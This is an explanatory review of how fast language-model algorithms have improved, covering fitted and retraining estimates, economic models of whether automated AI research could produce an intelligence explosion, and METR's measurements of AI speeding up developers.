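Researchers measure progress over many years either by fitting a formula to the published results of old and new models or by retraining models with old recipes. Published results cover the large models that companies built, but those models differ in many ways at once. Retraining lets researchers change one thing at a time, but the cost usually limits them to small models.

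### Estimates fitted to published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known historical estimate. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that better methods make each connection and each training token count for more every year:

L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is time in years, and g and h are the rates of improvement. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so compute efficiency grows at rate g + h.

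They fitted this formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This gain of 2.8 times a year is faster than in most other software, and it compounds to about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. Compute grew about a millionfold over those years, so it contributed more than better methods did.

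Ho and colleagues pointed out several weaknesses in their analysis. No two models in their data showed a 22,000-fold gain. The formula cannot separate gains due to better text from gains due to better use of the same text. Compute and methods also improved together, so it is hard to work out how much each contributed.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more serious problem. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If developers with better methods choose to use less data because they can match their rivals with less, models trained on more data will look only slightly better than the others. The formula will then underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the effect of the passage of time.

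Ho and colleagues' fit put the exponent for data at about 0.04, whereas a reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments put it at about 0.37. Whitfill's first guess is that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress could therefore be nine times too high, in which case compute needs would halve every six years instead of every eight months. But the estimate could also be too low if the developers with the most data also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, when true progress was 45% a year, estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93%, depending on which way data and the quality of methods were correlated.

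Later estimates used benchmark results and were mostly higher. Epoch AI used an early version of its capability index and three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe, so comparing them shows how much compute alone improves capability. Epoch AI attributed the rest of the improvement in the leading models to better recipes and data, which it estimated gave a gain of about six times a year. The estimate was five times using the first Llama generation, four using the second and twenty using Llama 3.1.

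MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. One way of averaging the lines gives a gain of about 60 times a year, which means the compute needed halves about every two months.

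Trend lines like these are often fitted to very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points would imply that training becomes more than 200 million times as efficient each year. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can also inflate the estimates. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

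### Retraining old recipes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They built a small modern Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with 3.6 million connections. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

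| Component | What it does | Largest gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | keeps signals in the network at a steady size | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser | adjusts the connections after each error | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding | tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| Activation function | sets how each unit responds to its input | 1.17 times |
| Learning-rate schedule | sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | less than 1.05 times |

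When Gundlach and colleagues reverted every component except the optimiser at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, much less than the factor of 3.55 predicted from the separate results. They compare reverting one component at a time to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

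They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that researchers used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and one further change in network design raises the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

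### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. As compute increased, removable loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its gain changes with compute. The modern Transformer and one with 2017-style components had nearly equal exponents, so the gain from the newer components stays about the same at every scale.

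Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training text also depends on scale. It differs little from OpenAI's 2020 rule at the model sizes OpenAI tested, but the gap widens for larger models.

The gains over an LSTM are much larger when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, than they are in the small experiments.

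| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' division of compute | 3.7 times |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data could explain the difference, but Fogelson has told readers that the paper doesn't claim it must. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might bring only about a 20-fold gain.

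Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a few old ideas yielding larger gains as compute grows. If developers adopted the Transformer and never improved it, but kept using more compute, their compute efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not relative to their own earlier Transformers. A formula that models efficiency as a function of time, like Ho and colleagues', would show exponential algorithmic progress even without new inventions.

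This kind of progress slows when compute growth slows. The 63% figure assumes that compute grows about fourfold a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, as it might once AI's share of the economy stops rising, the same relation would give about 15%. A research feedback loop could run into the same limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring little until developers have enough training compute to exploit them.

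The direction of this result is more certain than its size. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. But the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, the total would be 485 instead of 3,360, and if it were a quarter larger, the total would be 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and tuning the LSTMs better might narrow the gap.

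The models were also tiny, with at most 29 million connections. Reflection AI found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active connections, the ones a model uses for any given token. Small experiments may therefore miss changes that matter in larger models, or credit changes that stop helping as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 optimisers and found that most of the claimed advantages over the standard one disappeared when all were tuned equally carefully. The best alternatives still helped, but their advantage shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion connections.

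The gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network to process each token, may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed it was twofold at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another of 20 times at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. If they are right, scale-dependent ideas account for even more of past progress.

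### Crossing recipes with datasets

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so they could not measure the effect of better data. They note that newer datasets could matter more than older ones did, and cite a September 2026 experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han.

The experiment used one public recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. It tested all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and compared selected combinations at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They did not use pretraining loss because a model does best on text similar to its own training data.

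At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and making the same change to the recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 dataset, developers searched far more of the web and used a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

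Changing both the recipe and the dataset multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or by about 15 over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44. The shortfall resembles the one Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined components. Still, separate effects for recipe and dataset explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so the benefit of a better recipe doesn't seem to depend on using one particular dataset.

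The balance could be different for the largest models, which already used about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, a million times the experiment's largest compute budget. A small model needs so little text that it can train on only the best, but with equally strict filtering a large model soon runs out of new text and has to repeat it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites experiments with models of up to 9 billion connections in which training on unfiltered text gave better results than training on filtered text once the filtered text had been exhausted through repetition. Reflection AI's large model went through its code data 2.3 times on average. To keep its small tests realistic, the company gives the small models proportionally less data, so that they repeat it about as often as the large model does.

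Better recipes may matter more at large scale. Many changes to network design prevent a long training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that may never arise in a small run. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between designs can almost disappear among carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. One of the newer datasets, the Pile, includes research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, yet models trained on it did worse than models trained on the 2019 dataset. The benchmarks were mostly questions in ordinary English, so they probably captured little of the benefit of that variety. Models trained on the Pile might have done better than the others on a coding benchmark.

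A rough comparison of costs also suggests that data mattered more than learning algorithms for small models. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a modern program called nanochat can train a model that matches it for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this drop could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600.

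### The range of estimates and the gap in post-training

A 2026 review by Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 times a year for training as a whole, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The author says the guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Gain in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed recipes and datasets | 1.57 times | small models, scores on easy benchmarks |
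| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | small models, extrapolated to larger compute |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 times | published losses |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 6 times | benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | judgement from several sources, including post-training |
| MIRI | about 60 times | models with record-low compute at each level |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues did not count gains from data, and neither experiment included reinforcement learning. The benchmark-based estimates include some gains from later training, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks.

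The review finds tenfold annual gains hard to reconcile with the changes in models' design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so gains at that rate would compound to about a millionfold, yet their designs are not very different. Better data and scale-dependent innovations both help to explain the gap, but the author isn't sure that they fully account for it. Scale-dependence also can't easily explain why capabilities rose in the year before the review, when training compute grew little, so better data is a more likely reason for that rise.

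The largest unknown is post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to establish a trend. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. That was a single jump, so it doesn't give an annual rate. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training, without explaining it.

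Forethought suspects that gains from reinforcement learning also depend on scale. A model must occasionally solve a problem before training can reward the success, so a model that is too weak has nothing to learn from. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and this would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result.

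### Many small improvements or a few large ones

In the public record, a few large changes account for most of the gain. On a logarithmic scale, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer makes up 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2023. Most of the other changes they tested each produced a gain of less than 1.5 times.

People who build the models describe a steadier flow of improvements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times, and guessed that together these amount to about 4 times a year. Reflection AI cannot distinguish gains below 5% from noise. It periodically bundles many proposed changes and trains a larger model to check that they work together.

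Small gains could in principle sustain a fast trend. If their effects multiplied, 23 improvements of 5% each, or six of 20%, would triple efficiency in a year. A developer would probably need more improvements than that, because the gains in the combined experiments were smaller than the product of the individual gains.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts Amodei's figure, because a fourfold gain every year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000-fold. It suggests that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their computing power it uses falls from 60% to 40% in the larger system. If engineers bring that share back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain, even though the company uses its chips no better than before and has already counted the new ones as extra compute. The writer has never trained a language model and acknowledges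 that Amodei knows far more about the subject.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because companies keep many of their improvements secret. The answer matters most if compute growth slows. Small improvements that work equally well at every scale would continue to add up, but the Transformer's advantage over older designs would grow more slowly. New scale-dependent ideas would also be harder to find, because small tests may not reveal their value. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so developers need large experiments to find out which ones to keep.

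## Theory of when research gains compound and when bottlenecks hold them back

AI systems now do part of the research that improves algorithms and data. This feedback loop could keep accelerating progress, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Researchers use several economic models to estimate which effect is stronger. The simplest assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Others add work that only people can do, experiments that need more chips, and delays.

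### The returns-to-research condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the two effects with a made-up example. A data centre has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software efficient enough for two researchers to run on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers then need 4.5 months for the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If those doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

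The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research effort put into it. If A is the level of the technology, R is all the research effort so far and c is a constant, then

A = cRʳ

To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Now suppose AI does the research, and AI that is twice as good does twice as much of it per month. The workforce has then doubled by the time the next doubling begins, which therefore takes

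2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Effort compared with the last doubling | Time compared with the last doubling | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 |
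| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 |

Growth is superexponential if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1. Even when growth is slowing, it can still be fast for a while. With an r of 0.7, the technology improves 32-fold in less than ten months.

Ord's equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, uses the letter r for a different quantity. If returns to research are r, the exponent in that equation is 2 − 1/r, so returns of 1.5 give an exponent of 1.33 and returns of 0.7 give 0.57. The dividing line is 1 on both scales.

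With an r of 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 145 days, which means the formula must stop working before then. In practice, r would fall as software approached the best performance the chips allow, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

### Forethought's estimate of r for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought relies most on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which uses the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. The efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For older kinds of algorithm, central estimates ran from 0.8 to 3.5.

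Forethought then raises its estimate for AI software by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning and faster ways to run a model. It adds up to another factor of two for new abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss. Its best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4.

That guess describes research with a growing supply of chips. Forethought lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply, because part of the past progress may have depended on larger experiments. It concludes that a software explosion is fairly likely but far from certain. The case that r exceeds 1 is therefore weakest when the chip supply is fixed, as the simple model assumes. The later adjustments are judgements, and even the statistical estimate of 1.4 has a range that extends below 1.

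Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use newer estimates from three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. To calculate how quickly progress might accelerate, they use an equation that separates two effects:

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at the same time, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

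A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much. Economic models usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers presumably duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

The estimates may also be too high because they count the whole gain from scale-dependent innovations as the work of researchers, even though compute grew rapidly throughout the period. They may instead be too low because most leave out post-training. The measure of research effort is also crude, since it counts everyone who published in a field, and the result depends on where one draws the field's boundary.

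A company could test directly whether r is above 1 by keeping its compute fixed while its AI labour grew in step with the quality of its software. If each doubling in efficiency then took longer than the last, r would be below 1. If the doublings sped up at first and later slowed, the assumption that r is constant would be wrong.

### When the slowest part sets the pace

In the simple model, AI can speed up every task. If there are some tasks it can't speed up, they limit how much faster the whole project can go, a rule known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes nine days and the rest still takes ten, so the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. Making the same 90% of the work a hundred times faster cuts the project to 10.9 days. Even if that work took no time, the project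 would still take ten days, so it can't go more than ten times faster.

A second case involves obstacles that researchers attack in parallel. Suppose ten independent obstacles stand in the way of some goal, researchers work on all of them at once, and each takes two years on average. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so an obstacle that still stands is as likely to fall next month as it was in the first month. The first falls after 2/10 of a year on average, the next after a further 2/9, and so on until only one remains, which takes another two years. The expected wait for all ten is

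2 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 5.9 years

Researchers overcome half of the ten obstacles within about 1.3 years, so early progress is a misleading guide to when the work will be finished. If AI helps them overcome nine of the obstacles ten times faster but doesn't help with the tenth, the expected time to overcome all ten drops only to 2.1 years.

Researchers can also remove obstacles one at a time, because they often discover the next only after removing the last. Ten obstacles that each take an average of two years would then take about 20 years. If removing each one doubles performance, performance doubles about every two years, and random delays largely average out over many obstacles. On a logarithmic chart, this produces roughly the same straight line as a feedback loop with an r of 1, even though better performance doesn't speed up the research. The smoothness of a past trend is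 therefore poor evidence for or against a feedback loop.

Bottlenecks can also cut short a burst of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers training with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of compute, making that one ten times more efficient cuts total compute by a factor of 1.8. Making it a hundred times more efficient cuts the total by a factor of 1.98, and no further improvement to that process alone can bring the factor to two. According to the paper, AI will probably help most with work that it can easily check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. A real acceleration could therefore begin with the first kind of work and end when the second becomes the bottleneck.

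These calculations assume that the slow tasks are necessary and that nobody finds a way around them. If a project in which 10% of the work supposedly had to be done by humans went 50 times faster, one of those assumptions would be wrong.

### Jones's model of AI in research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, generalises Amdahl's law to a laboratory that can move its budget between tasks. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up research in this model:

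- the share of research tasks that machines can do
- how productive machines are at those tasks
- θ, which sets how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the whole.

Formally, progress depends on a generalised average, with exponent θ, of output across all tasks. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and very high output on one task makes up for low output on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. For example, the harmonic mean of 1 and 1 is 1, and increasing one of them without limit only raises the mean towards 2.

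Jones takes θ to be −1 in the main examples and assumes that a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people. Under these assumptions, research would become 2.25 times faster if machines were infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and that is the most that improving them at those tasks can achieve. Those tasks account for a third of the delay, so eliminating that delay makes research 1.5 times faster. Spending the money saved on the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5.

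The limit rises steeply as machines take over human tasks.

| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however productive the machines are. The more tasks they take over beyond that point, the less productive they need to be. At 60% of the human tasks, they must become 100 times as productive to reach a tenfold speed-up, but at 80% they need to become only ten times as productive.

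The model doesn't by itself predict a slowdown. With θ at −1, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the maximum speed. If each generation of AI kept halving that share, the maximum speed would keep rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into its equations, where better technology both gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect determines how long human work remains a bottleneck.

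Jones's evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated θ at about −1 for the median field. But that study measured how well researchers substitute for one another, not how well machines substitute for people. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that calculation was only one of many necessary tasks, but weaker evidence about the effect of a system that could do most of them.

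How much bottlenecks limit progress also differs between fields. Jones thinks a superintelligent system could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, where the work is almost all thinking, but might speed up particle physics only modestly. AI research lies somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but can still take months and cost a great deal.

Jones calculates the immediate speed-up for a fixed budget and does not model a feedback loop over many generations. If ideas get harder to find, the long-run gain is smaller. The model would be wrong if research sped up far beyond the limit it predicts from the measured share of tasks done by humans. Jones proposes measuring θ with experiments that vary how much work goes into individual tasks and record the effect on the final result.

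### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

A company that had automated all its work would still need chips to test its ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion based on software alone. How strong the objection is depends on how well more or better researchers can make up for a lack of compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

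The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 2, companies use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, they keep the ratio unchanged, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

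A standard formula for the research effort F produced by compute K and researchers L is

F = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a sets how much weight compute has. The table shows how much F grows when compute stays fixed, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
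| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the feedback loop can produce explosive growth if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, millions of AI researchers soon run short of compute, and growth becomes explosive only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

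One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The main version of the analysis compares raw compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

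The second version counts only experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. If a company trains models that are ten times as large and its research compute also grows tenfold, it can run only as many of these experiments as before. Chips got cheaper, but the experiments grew so much that their price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers could not substitute for these experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

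The same data therefore imply either that extra researchers can largely replace compute or that they are useless without more of it. Which is right depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the largest models grow. If researchers could always extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest models, a company could run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute, but σ, the measure of how easily researchers can substitute for compute, would not change. To avoid the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

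Neither estimate is reliable. The employee counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The only figure Whitfill and Wu had for research compute was for OpenAI in 2024, when the company reportedly spent a third as much on it as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

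The same paper suggests a better test: companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be a serious bottleneck for now.

### The danger of extrapolating far

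Even a good estimate of σ would apply only to modest changes from today's mix of chips and people. A software explosion might multiply the workforce by thousands, and the formula can give absurd answers over such a range. For example, if a company had all of today's chips and a single researcher, the formula with σ at 0.5 and equal weights predicts that adding any number of researchers would at most double its speed.

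Defenders of the formula can reply that equal weights would be wrong for that company. A lone researcher could not use more chips, so labour should get nearly all the weight. Real companies compete for both chips and talented people, so more of either still seems to be useful today.

Companies' past spending on chips counts against a low σ in the first version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, but not in the second. At the growth rate of 4.4 times a year that Epoch AI reports, training compute rises more than 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers has grown far less. If raw compute and labour were strong complements, labour would have become the overwhelming bottleneck, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips. Instead, that share has grown. This doesn't count against a low σ in the second version because the number of experiments near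 the largest scale has grown far less than raw compute.

An AI company whose researchers all thought ten times more slowly than people do would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI does. It would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping exactly at human speed. But the slow company would leave many of its chips idle, whereas researchers at real companies often want more chips than they can get. So faster thinking may well help beyond the human level, with a smaller gain from each further increase.

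The returns-to-research model has the same weakness. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth in an explosion. Taken literally, the models also imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress instantly, even though researchers must solve some problems in sequence.

### Time and data

Each turn of the feedback loop takes time, however many researchers there are. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time, AI could still improve superexponentially if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last. The formula for r assumes that every small improvement is put to use immediately, but large training runs can take three months or more.

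Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion but not to prevent one. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. It can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Nobody has shown that either method could keep shortening the time between useful generations for long. If that time stopped falling while AI labour multiplied, training time would be the likelier bottleneck.

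Data could also hold back the loop. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so an explosion need not depend on a growing supply of data. That is true by definition, but much of the measured progress came from collecting and selecting better text. AI can automate the selection and generate programming problems to practice on, but in biology it may have to wait for the results of experiments.

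### The condition before full automation

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the r condition cannot tell us whether the loop sustains itself today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a more general condition, in which growth accelerates without any increase in compute or human labour if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the returns to research
- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
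- the number of ECI points gained for each proportional increase in the efficiency of algorithms.

The paper estimates the first from growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, the returns to research are about 1. It estimates the third from the relation between training compute and ECI scores, which implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise effort by at least 15%.

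Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. If that figure is right, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest ones.

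The threshold is very uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed in 2026, and research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, the figure the paper cites for pretraining at the largest scale, the threshold is about 18%. The calculation also assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as the same increase in training compute. This is doubtful because the gains from some innovations depend on scale.

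To narrow this range, economists need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They have almost no figures for AI labour.

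## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The speed of the feedback loop depends on how much AI speeds up research, and people who use AI are poor judges of that. METR showed this in early 2025 with a randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers. AI companies have since published many figures of their own, and in 2026 one of them let METR examine its internal data.

### Programmers who felt faster but worked more slowly

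Becker, Rush and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used an AI-assisted code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

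Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, and it was measured in people who already knew their code extremely well. The programmers' misjudgment has stayed more relevant, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

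In August 2025, METR began a larger trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted its method (METR, 2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial worked an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new participants 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. These estimates were probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. It also became hard to time developers who ran several agents at once.

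Surveys of AI companies' staff avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people took part and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say that AI makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers did. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, under which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. The post describes a speed-up of that size as very unlikely.

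### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve, rather than how its people work. A small METR team spent 11 weeks doing this at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

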